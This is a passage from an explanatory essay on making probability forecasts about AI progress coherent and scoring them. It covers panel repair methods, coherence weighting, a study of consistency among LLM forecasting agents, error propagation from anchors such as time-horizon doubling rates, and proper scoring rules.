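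Making forecasts consistent sometimes improves accuracy by more than the guaranteed minimum. For the expert who gives a 60% chance of a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2028 and a 65% chance of a 200-hour horizon, projection changes both forecasts to 62.5%. This reduces their total squared error by 0.00125 if the horizon passes both levels or neither. If it ends up between them, the reduction is 0.051, because the original forecasts implied a negative probability for that outcome.

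The repair depends on which score is used. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) explains that each proper score has its own measure of distance, and that moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set under that measure improves the score by at least the distance moved. Suppose exactly one of three companies will be first to build an Automated Coder, and a forecaster gives them 60%, 60% and 2%. The nearest coherent set is 50%, 50% and 0% under the Brier score, and about 49.3%, 49.3% and 1.3% under the logarithmic score. If the forecaster publishes the Brier repair and the third company wins, the logarithmic penalty is infinite because the forecast gave that outcome a probability of zero. The logarithmic repair is therefore preferable for forecasting rare catastrophes.

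Making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate when one of them is conditional. The rule linking a conditional forecast to the others involves multiplication, so the coherent sets no longer form a convex shape (one without dents). In the earlier licensing example, an expert gave a 50% chance that a law passes, 70% that a company sues if it does, and 42% that both happen. The nearest coherent set is about 53%, 72% and 38%. Suppose we score the conditional forecast only if the law passes. If the law passes and a company sues, the repair raises the total score from 0.676 to 0.684, where lower is better. One solution is to convert the conditional forecast into a second forecast of both events, 0.50 × 0.70 = 35%, and average it with the 42%. The guarantee that repair won't worsen the total score then holds for the three unconditional forecasts. The repaired chance of both events is 38.5%,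 and the conditional forecast becomes 38.5 ÷ 50 = 77%.

### Repairing a whole panel's answers

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, applied projection to panels of forecasters. Their *coherent approximation principle* pools everyone's forecasts and finds the coherent set closest to them. When every member is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary average. The method also works when members contradict themselves or skip questions, either of which can make the average incoherent.

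*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example in which three people each answer two of three questions, and no one's own answers conflict. The last column adds the nearest coherent set.

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% | 67.5% |
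| B | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| A and B | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Based on the averages, "A and B" is twice as likely as B. Planners often face this problem when they collect AI forecasts from several surveys that ask different people different questions.

Finding the nearest coherent set of forecasts is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking for coherence is hard in general. If someone gives 100% to each of several complicated statements, the forecasts are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and checking that is a difficult problem in logic. A direct calculation needs an unknown for every combination of outcomes, and 30 yes/no events have more than a billion combinations. Osherson and Vardi used a random search instead, which took hours for a panel of ordinary size.

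Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues devised a method that makes forecasts consistent in seconds. It splits the forecasts into small groups, such as an event with its opposite, or "A and B" with A and B. It then repairs the groups one at a time, and repeats the cycle because repairing one group can make another inconsistent. For example, suppose an expert gives 60%, 65% and 70% to horizons of 100, 200 and 400 hours, when the probability should not rise with the horizon. Repairing the first pair gives 62.5%, 62.5% and 70%. Repairing the second pair gives 62.5%, 66.25% and 66.25%, which puts the first pair out of order again. Further rounds bring all three to 65%.

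No step can raise the summed Brier score, whatever the outcomes, so an analyst can stop at any point without having worsened it. The resulting forecasts satisfy the rules within each group, but contradictions between groups can remain.

### How much repair helped human forecasters

Predd and colleagues tried this on five sets of forecasts by students, basketball enthusiasts and homeowners. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events. Ten were simple, such as a stock going up, and 24 combined two simple events with "and" or "or". These are the average Brier scores:

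| Subject | People | Original forecasts | Each person repaired separately | Simple average | Whole panel repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

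Repairing each person's forecasts lowered the Brier score by 9–19%, and repairing the panel's forecasts beat the simple average by 3–14%. The theorem guaranteed an improvement whatever the outcomes, so only the size of the improvement, not its direction, is evidence for the method. The gains are large because people contradict themselves a lot when asked about many "and" and "or" combinations. A panel asked only for threshold forecasts in order would probably gain much less.

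A second measure, *slope*, is a fairer test because no theorem guarantees that repair will improve it. Slope is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that did not. Repairing each person's forecasts separately raised it in all five sets, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for house prices and pollution, so the repaired forecasts distinguished better between what happened and what didn't. Repairing the whole panel gave a lower slope than separate repair in four of the five sets, and for economic indicators the slope was no better than that of the original forecasts.

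Even after each person's answers became coherent, the stock and housing forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) develops the method further. The method is useful in practice because experts can choose which events to assess, so a planner does not have to ask an economist about chip design.

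The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) compared plain repair with versions that gave more weight to people who seemed more credible, judged by their own coherence and closeness to the consensus. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate and took about as long to run. But all the estimates concerned a single election, and results in different states tend to move together, so the estimates are much weaker evidence than forecasts of half a million separate events would be. A method that suited 2008 might not suit another year.

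*Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* reports that, on the same data, correcting for people's psychological biases, which repair had left in place, improved accuracy beyond what repair achieved. Letting the analyst fix some numbers in place before the repair also helped. A planner could use that option to keep a well-researched anchor at its stated value while adjusting the less careful answers to match it.

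### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence can also help an analyst decide how much weight to give each expert. Most weighting methods require a record of each expert's past accuracy or an extra test, but coherence weighting requires only two logically related answers from each person. This is useful for AI forecasts because few experts have a long record.

The main experiment is in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013). *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel et al., 2023) describes its design and reanalyses the data. Fifty-eight psychology students estimated the probability that each of four statements was true, for each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Since they can't both have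 been first, the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "either". The researchers adjusted each student's probabilities to make them consistent, then averaged them, giving more weight to students whose answers had needed less adjustment. Together, the two steps improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

One formula for the weights is

weight = e^(−β × distance),

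where the distance is how far a person's answers are from the nearest coherent set, and β controls how severely the analyst penalises incoherence. A student who has no idea might say 50% for Armstrong, 50% for Aldrin and 50% for "one or the other". The nearest coherent answers are 33%, 33% and 67%, at a distance of 0.29. Someone who knows the answer might be off by only 0.02. With β at 10, the second student gets about 15 times the weight of the first. With β at 100, the first student's weight is practically zero. Collins and colleagues found that weighting can sometimes reduce accuracy, especially when it is this extreme, because the average then relies on very few people.

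The example also suggests why weighting works for general knowledge. A student who knows who first walked on the moon gives coherent answers without trying, and one who is guessing often doesn't, so coherence is a sign of knowledge. But nobody knows in that sense when AI systems will do most of a company's research. An expert may give coherent answers about this because they are trained in probability or careful by temperament, rather than because they know about AI.

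Collins and colleagues also found that coherence on one task did little to predict accuracy on another, so a general-knowledge quiz is a poor way to choose AI forecasters. They found that weighting forecasters by coherence helps less when the question format makes coherence trivial to achieve. The survey software in the conditional-trees study prompted forecasters to revise incoherent answers, which makes the forecasts more consistent but removes most of the differences between people that coherence weighting relies on. An analyst who wants both consistent forecasts and coherence weights can record each person's first answers before showing any warnings.

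### Forecasts that break no rule but make no sense

According to FutureSearch, the best AI forecasters rarely break the rules of probability outright, so projection has less to correct. Its study, *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, examines sets of forecasts that are coherent but implausible. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent because Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%. But they imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, there is a 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% chance that it invades Austria. A sensible correction raises the first forecast a little and lowers the second a lot.

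FutureSearch has a language model look for such problems across related questions and revise the forecasts. It tested this method by pastcasting with a frozen copy of the web. Nine agents, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, answered the same 1,430 yes/no questions. The reviewing model went through the questions in date order so that it could not use a later question to revise an earlier forecast. FutureSearch measured each agent's inconsistency by how far the review moved its forecasts.

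The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Earlier, Paleka and colleagues found correlations ranging from strong to slightly negative, depending on the check and the questions. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 26 differed significantly in consistency, but only 22 did in Brier score.

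The revisions lowered every agent's Brier score, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of the nine gains were statistically significant:

| Agent | Brier gain | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | p < 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5, run through OpenAI's own agent software | 0.0017 | p < 0.05 |

The other five gains, including 0.0003 for Opus 5, could easily be due to chance. Agents that needed more revision tended to gain more.

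A forecaster who believes 40% but states 50% has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse, which is the square of the 10-point error. A gain of 0.0031 is therefore equivalent to removing an error of about 5.6 percentage points from every forecast, and a gain of 0.0003 is equivalent to removing an error of less than 2 points. FutureSearch's *World Modeling*, which documents the product, explains that the review doesn't change the forecasts for most benchmark questions because they have no related questions. The forecasts it did change improved by 0.0048 on average, equivalent to removing an error of about 7 points. On the company's leaderboard, 0.003 is roughly the gap between second and fourth place.

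De Finetti's theorem does not explain these gains. If the original forecasts were already coherent, no other set could have scored better in every possible outcome, so the revisions could have made them less accurate. The improvement shows that the reviewing model made good judgements about the world, but consistency may not have been the reason. A capable model might also have improved the forecasts by reviewing each question separately, and FutureSearch does not report a comparison with such a review.

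The 0.85 correlation has a similar weakness. The reviewing model judges what is implausible, so an agent with a similar view of the world will need fewer revisions. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that agree with it will tend to be accurate, however internally consistent they are. The nine agents are also not independent cases, since several are the same model run in different ways. Opus 5, which tops both rankings, was trained on data up to May 2026, and the questions cover May and June. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model had memorized the outcomes and found none, but calls the model's ranking provisional.

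FutureSearch was also testing its own product, since the review runs by default on every forecast it sells. It has published the individual revisions for five of the agents, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

### Can consistency identify good forecasts of the 2030s?

All the questions in the study resolved within weeks or months. But FutureSearch argues that consistency can also show which agents to trust on questions that take decades to resolve, because it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. It calls consistency the best signal for such questions, while warning against trusting any single number that far ahead. Testing this claim on current AI models would take decades. Asking them to forecast from the standpoint of 2016 instead would not be a fair test, because their training data covers what happened next.

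FutureSearch reasons that a set of individually sensible forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if they are all wrong in a coordinated direction, and that producing such a set takes effort. This assumption is plausible for a thousand questions about next month's elections, prices and court rulings, where a mistake about one has little to do with the others. But forecasts about AI over ten years share a few assumptions, such as how fast the time horizon doubles and whether investment keeps growing. Getting one of these wrong makes hundreds of forecasts wrong in the same direction without any effort.

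In the conditional-trees study, the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 17% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Either figure can be part of a coherent set of forecasts, but each group could find the other's set implausible. A model asked to remove implausible forecasts would have to favor one group's forecasts over the other's, and the size of its revisions would then measure how far each group's forecasts were from the model's own.

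People's old forecasts offer a partial test, because the forecasters could not have known the outcomes. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, so researchers can now score answers about what would happen within ten years and check whether the more coherent respondents were also more accurate. A positive result would still be about people rather than AI agents, and with only three answers per milestone, respondents had few chances to contradict themselves.

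Consistency is even less informative about the accuracy of forecasts derived from one joint distribution, because the formula makes them coherent whatever anchors the expert gives. The doubling-time example produced 15 threshold forecasts from a median of 4 months. If the expert had given a median of 12 months, with the same spread on a log scale, the chance of a 128-hour horizon by month 12 would have been about 0.6% instead of 50%, and the other 14 forecasts would also have been lower. Both sets of forecasts pass every consistency check, and projection would leave both unchanged, but at least one set must be badly wrong.

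The planner can learn about the expert from coherence only by asking more questions than the model needs. The direct question about R was an extra one, and the expert's answer of 25% conflicted with the 34% implied by the other three answers. Projection could remove the conflict by changing all four numbers slightly, but asking the expert which answer to reconsider may bring out a reason that none of the numbers reflects.

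## How far does an error in one anchor spread, and how can the set be scored?

Suppose that the expert who gave the doubling time of the record horizon a median of 4 months should have said 7. Keeping the spread on the log scale the same, the forecasts for month 18 change as follows. (**Examples in this section use invented numbers unless they name a source.**)

| Threshold | Median of 4 months | Median of 7 months |
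|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 97% | 72% |
| 128 hours | 82% | 36% |
| 256 hours | 61% | 16% |
| 512 hours | 40% | 6% |
| 1,024 hours | 26% | 3% |

Both columns are coherent, and every forecast falls by the same 1.28 standard deviations on the bell-curve scale. The forecasts for 128 and 256 hours lose the most percentage points, about 45 each, but 1,024 hours becomes a tenth as likely. An ordinary error in a median can therefore make a planner's estimate of an extreme outcome wrong by a large factor.

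An error in the starting value does less damage than an error in the doubling time, because it shifts the trend by the same proportion at every date instead of growing. If the record at month 0 was really 12 hours instead of 16, the trend is a third too high throughout, and the chance of reaching 128 hours by month 18 falls from 82% to 74%. With a 4-month doubling time, the trend reaches 362 hours at month 18, compared with 95 hours for a 7-month doubling time. That gap is almost fourfold, and by month 36 it is more than fourteenfold.

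Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain. In the earlier chain, H (a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2028) affects R (AI systems doing most of the research at some company by the end of 2029), which affects L (a licensing law by the end of 2030). If the chance of H should be 40% instead of 60%, the chance of R falls from 34% to 26% and that of L from 20.2% to 17.8%. R changes by 0.4 times the error in H, because R is 40 points more likely with H than without it, and L changes by 0.3 times the change in R. To find the anchors that matter most, a planner can change each one by a plausible amount and recompute the set.

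The difference between doubling times of 4 and 7 months is realistic. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days (roughly 4.4 months) in 2025, 185 days (6.1 months) in 2024 and 210 days (6.9 months) over the longer record. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, but expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

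Even an accurate measurement of past growth can be a poor anchor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI systems hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An expert who extrapolated the growth rate from the easier range would forecast later doublings too early.

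### How AI anchors have fared

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
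| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four. These four mistakes are not independent, because all the results depended on how fast language models improved.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters' median for the carbon dioxide that equipment would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The record therefore doesn't support raising every technology forecast.

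Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median was more accurate than individuals by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend. A planner can easily calculate a trend forecast and score it alongside the expert's anchor. The tournament is less useful for choosing whom to trust about 2100, because participants' short-run accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risks.

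In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes and checked how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the true value.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
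|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
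| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Some people answered before OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so its interval figure may refer to the old result.)

The anchors for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, those for SWE-bench and public concern were too high, and the other three were too low. The revenue forecast started from too low a baseline and underestimated growth. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used an August figure for OpenAI, while the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the corrected baseline. Correcting the baseline therefore removes less than half of the $14.4 billion shortfall, and the rest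 comes from underestimating growth.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three related questions are very little evidence.

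Some forecasts of the time horizon for 2025 were much too high. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter pointed out that one trend line in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the founders of the AI Futures Project, reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured 27 minutes for that model, about a ninth as long. The following May, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on a revised set of tasks. When a quantity grows this fast, a forecast can be nine times too high for a given date but only some months too early.

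The first evidence from 2026 points the other way. On January 14, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20% and 80% quantiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

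Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt also expected too little acceleration (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with research. METR's interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so its low end is about the top of Greenblatt's range.

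METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, was slightly below the 3.4 hours that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected by the end of 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. By that estimate, the record already exceeds the panel's median forecast.

The resolution rules therefore have to name which measurement counts. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. METR also warns that it may measure a model late or skip it. A planner can specify the version of the task set, the date for reading the result, and how the forecast resolves if METR publishes no figure.

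### One wrong assumption can spoil a thousand scores

A thousand derived forecasts give a thousand Brier scores, but they may contain little more evidence than a handful. If the forecasts' errors are equally variable, the average error is as informative as one from

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts, where n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With 1,000 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. Adding another 9,000 forecasts of the same kind doesn't help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten unrelated subjects with 100 forecasts each would be worth about 48 independent forecasts, even if the errors within each subject were correlated at 0.2.

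Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how shared causes can reward the wrong forecaster. Somebody secretly tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, every later toss of a second coin has either a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. A forecaster who knows only these rules should say 50% for each later toss. Here are the expected logarithmic scores per toss, where higher is better:

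| Forecast for every toss | If the chance of heads is 2/3 | If it is 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The forecaster who says 50% has the best average score but will almost never win a long contest, because one of the bold forecasters will have guessed the hidden result. Any two later tosses have a correlation of 1/9, so however many there are, they count for no more than nine independent tosses.

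In AI forecasting, the hidden result might be whether the doubling time stays near 4 months or returns to 7. The top forecaster in a ranking based on that one trend may simply have bet on the right side. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, varying both when the forecasts are made and when the outcomes occur. If all the forecasts date from January 2026, resolving half of them in June and half in December still tests only one view of the trend.

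### Scoring the whole distribution

Averaging Brier scores over thresholds also depends on which thresholds the planner happened to choose. Fifty nearly identical questions between 500 and 550 hours would outweigh everything else. The *continuous ranked probability score* avoids this by adding up squared errors over every possible level:

score = ∫ (F(x) − I(x))² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, and I(x) is 0 if x is below the outcome and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

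For time horizons, it makes sense to measure x in doublings, so that the step from 64 to 128 hours counts as much as the step from 512 to 1,024. The thresholds in the first table are one doubling apart, so adding their Brier scores approximates the integral over that range. Suppose the record at month 18 is 300 hours. The forecasts based on a 4-month median score 0.03² + 0.18² + 0.39² + 0.40² + 0.26² = 0.41, while those based on a 7-month median score 1.20. Levels outside the table add a little more to both scores.

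Sometimes a panel publishes only two quantiles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that top AI companies' valuation per employee in 2026 would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. An *interval score* adds the width of the interval between the quantiles to a penalty for missing the outcome, and lower scores are better. Width counts because anyone can capture the outcome with a very wide interval. For a 50% interval, the penalty is four times the distance by which the outcome lies outside. If the true figure were $25 million, the panel's interval would score 8 + 4 × 4 = 24, and a wider interval from $10 million to $30 million would do better, with 20.

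Squared errors also give little weight to skill with rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on every other question, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another gives 5% on every rare-event question but scores 0.15 on the rest instead of 0.25, averaging about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, but a planner worried about catastrophes may prefer the first.

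The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it is also sensitive to wrongly recorded outcomes. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fixed share of outcomes is recorded wrongly. If that share is 2%, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by never forecasting below 3.8% or above 96.2%. A planner who uses this score on AI measurements should check surprising results before counting them.

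### Conditional forecasts that never count

We can score a forecast of R given H only if H happens; otherwise it is void. H has a 60% chance, so we will probably be able to score this one, and if H doesn't happen, we can score the forecast of R without H instead. But a forecast that depends on a 2% event has a 98% chance of being void, so a planner would need about 1,000 of them to get 20 that can be scored. Conditions that come true together might also all reflect the same surprise.

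Forecasters also have little reason to work on forecasts whose conditions are unlikely. Being off by 50 percentage points adds 0.25 to the expected Brier score if the condition occurs. If the condition has a 2% chance of occurring, the expected penalty is only 0.005, the same as for being off by 7 points on a question that is certain to resolve.

Questions can become void for other reasons. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median answer was 40%. OpenAI then removed the category, so Epoch AI could not score any of the answers.

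A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met, so it helps to add forecasts with milder conditions that test the same assumption. For example, a planner who uses the Gumbel copula to forecast revenue if the horizon is in its top tenth could also score the copula's forecast for a horizon in its top quarter, which is two and a half times as likely. A good score there would support the copula but would not prove that it describes more extreme outcomes. Adding milder conditions is better than replacing the conditional forecast with a forecast that both events will happen. The joint forecast always resolves, but if the condition fails, it is false however good the forecast of the link was.

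### Keeping three records

A single average score mixes up three kinds of error, so a planner should record them separately:

- For each anchor, the exact wording, date, answer and source of the outcome.
- For each dependence assumption, the copula, network link or conditional probability, and the pairs of outcomes that test it.
- For each derived forecast, the anchors and assumptions it came from.

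The logarithmic score makes it possible to separate the link from the two marginal forecasts. If H and R both happen, then

ln P(H and R) = ln P(H) + ln P(R) + ln[P(H and R) ÷ (P(H) × P(R))].

With the invented expert's numbers, this is −1.20 = −0.51 − 1.08 + 0.39. The last term, +0.39, is credit for linking the events instead of treating them as independent. If H happens and R does not, that term is −0.28, a penalty for the link. Even if every number is right, the term averages only about 0.1 per pair, so the planner needs many pairs to learn whether the links improve the forecasts.

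People who agree about each of two events separately can still disagree about how one affects the other. Metaculus introduced paired conditional questions partly for this reason. For example, two forecasters might give the same forecasts for the Bing search engine's market share and for the market value of Google's parent company, but have very different ideas of how one affects the other. Forecasting the company's value under each outcome for Bing's share shows this difference.

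A link that Naam describes between AI measurements may have failed in this way. Among models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. An estimate based on a similar index at Anthropic puts the newest models' horizon at 30 to 40 hours. But on real tasks inside AI companies, Naam finds 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

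These numbers do not prove that the index predicts METR's benchmark badly. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But a planner who used the index to forecast automated research would need to record both the link from the index to the benchmark and the link from the benchmark to real work.

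The second link is especially uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate is still well below the 80% that H requires, and H's tasks are much longer, at 100 hours. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. So H could happen on a benchmark before models have the kind of judgement that R requires.

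### Updating the rest of the set

When one question resolves, the planner can replace the other forecasts with the ones conditional on that outcome. If H happens, the chance of R becomes 50% and the chance of L becomes 25%.

An outcome can also change how much weight each anchor deserves. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two experts, one whose median doubling time is 4 months and another whose median is 7, both with the usual spread. Their combined forecast gives a 59% chance of reaching 128 hours by month 18. Month 12 then passes without reaching it. The first expert had given a 50% chance of a miss at month 12 and the second 90%, so the second expert's weight rises to 0.90 ÷ (0.50 + 0.90) = 64%. After the miss, the first expert's distribution implies a 65% chance by month 18 and the second's implies 29%. The combined forecast falls to 0.36 × 65% + 0.64 × 29%, or about 42%.

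A forecaster should revise less after a noisy measurement than after an exact one. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, so the standard error is roughly 0.9 doublings. A forecaster whose uncertainty about the model was one doubling should move only about halfway towards METR's estimate on a log scale.

If the dependence assumption is wrong, a correct measurement of one quantity can make forecasts of others worse. In the earlier forecasts for month 12, a leading laboratory's revenue had a 10% chance of exceeding $200 billion. Suppose the horizon that month turns out to be about 5,000 hours, the 99% quantile of its forecast. All four models below match the expert's anchors.

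| Model | Updated chance that revenue exceeds $200 billion | Brier score if it does | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 14% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Clayton copula | 21% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian copula | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gumbel copula | 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| No update | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Someone using the Gumbel copula will also raise every forecast that depends on revenue, such as those for investment or hiring. If progress and revenue are only weakly linked at such extremes, these forecasts will all be too high, and leaving them alone would have been better. An extreme outcome is therefore a good reason to ask the expert about the link again before recomputing the set.

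Forecasters who agree on a benchmark forecast can reasonably react differently to the same result. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects AGI relatively soon, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so a high score should move Lifland's date more than Erdil's. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected them later (p = 0.39 for the difference). Those accuracy scores cannot settle which group is right about how benchmark results relate to AGI timelines.

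Planners can test an update if they save the forecasts from before and after it. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters overreacted slightly, but the update brought them closer to the outcome.

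## What corrects mistaken forecasts about AI where no liquid market exists?

Scoring reveals a mistaken forecast only after the question resolves, which is too late for a decision that depends on a forecast about 2035. In a liquid market, where people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much, traders earn money by correcting a wrong price before the question resolves. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if H (a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2028) happens costs 40 cents, and a trader has good reason to think the chance is 60%. (Examples in this section use invented numbers unless they name a source.) Each contract has an expected profit of 20 cents. If the trader can buy 50,000 contracts near that price, the expected profit is about $10,000, and the buying pushes the price towards 60 cents. If only 500 are on offer, the expected profit is $100, which may not pay for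 the time it takes to read the evidence.

Arbitrageurs instead correct contradictions between prices. Like the trader in the earlier licensing example, they can profit from conflicting prices without having an opinion about the events. For example, they can buy a "yes" and a "no" contract on the same question when the two together cost less than $1. But arbitrage cannot remove a false belief that most traders share. If contracts on three rival companies cost 50, 30 and 20 cents, the prices are coherent because they add up to $1, even if the third company is almost certain to win. Only a trader who knows the third company's real chances and has money to bet can correct those prices.

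### How hard are market prices to beat?

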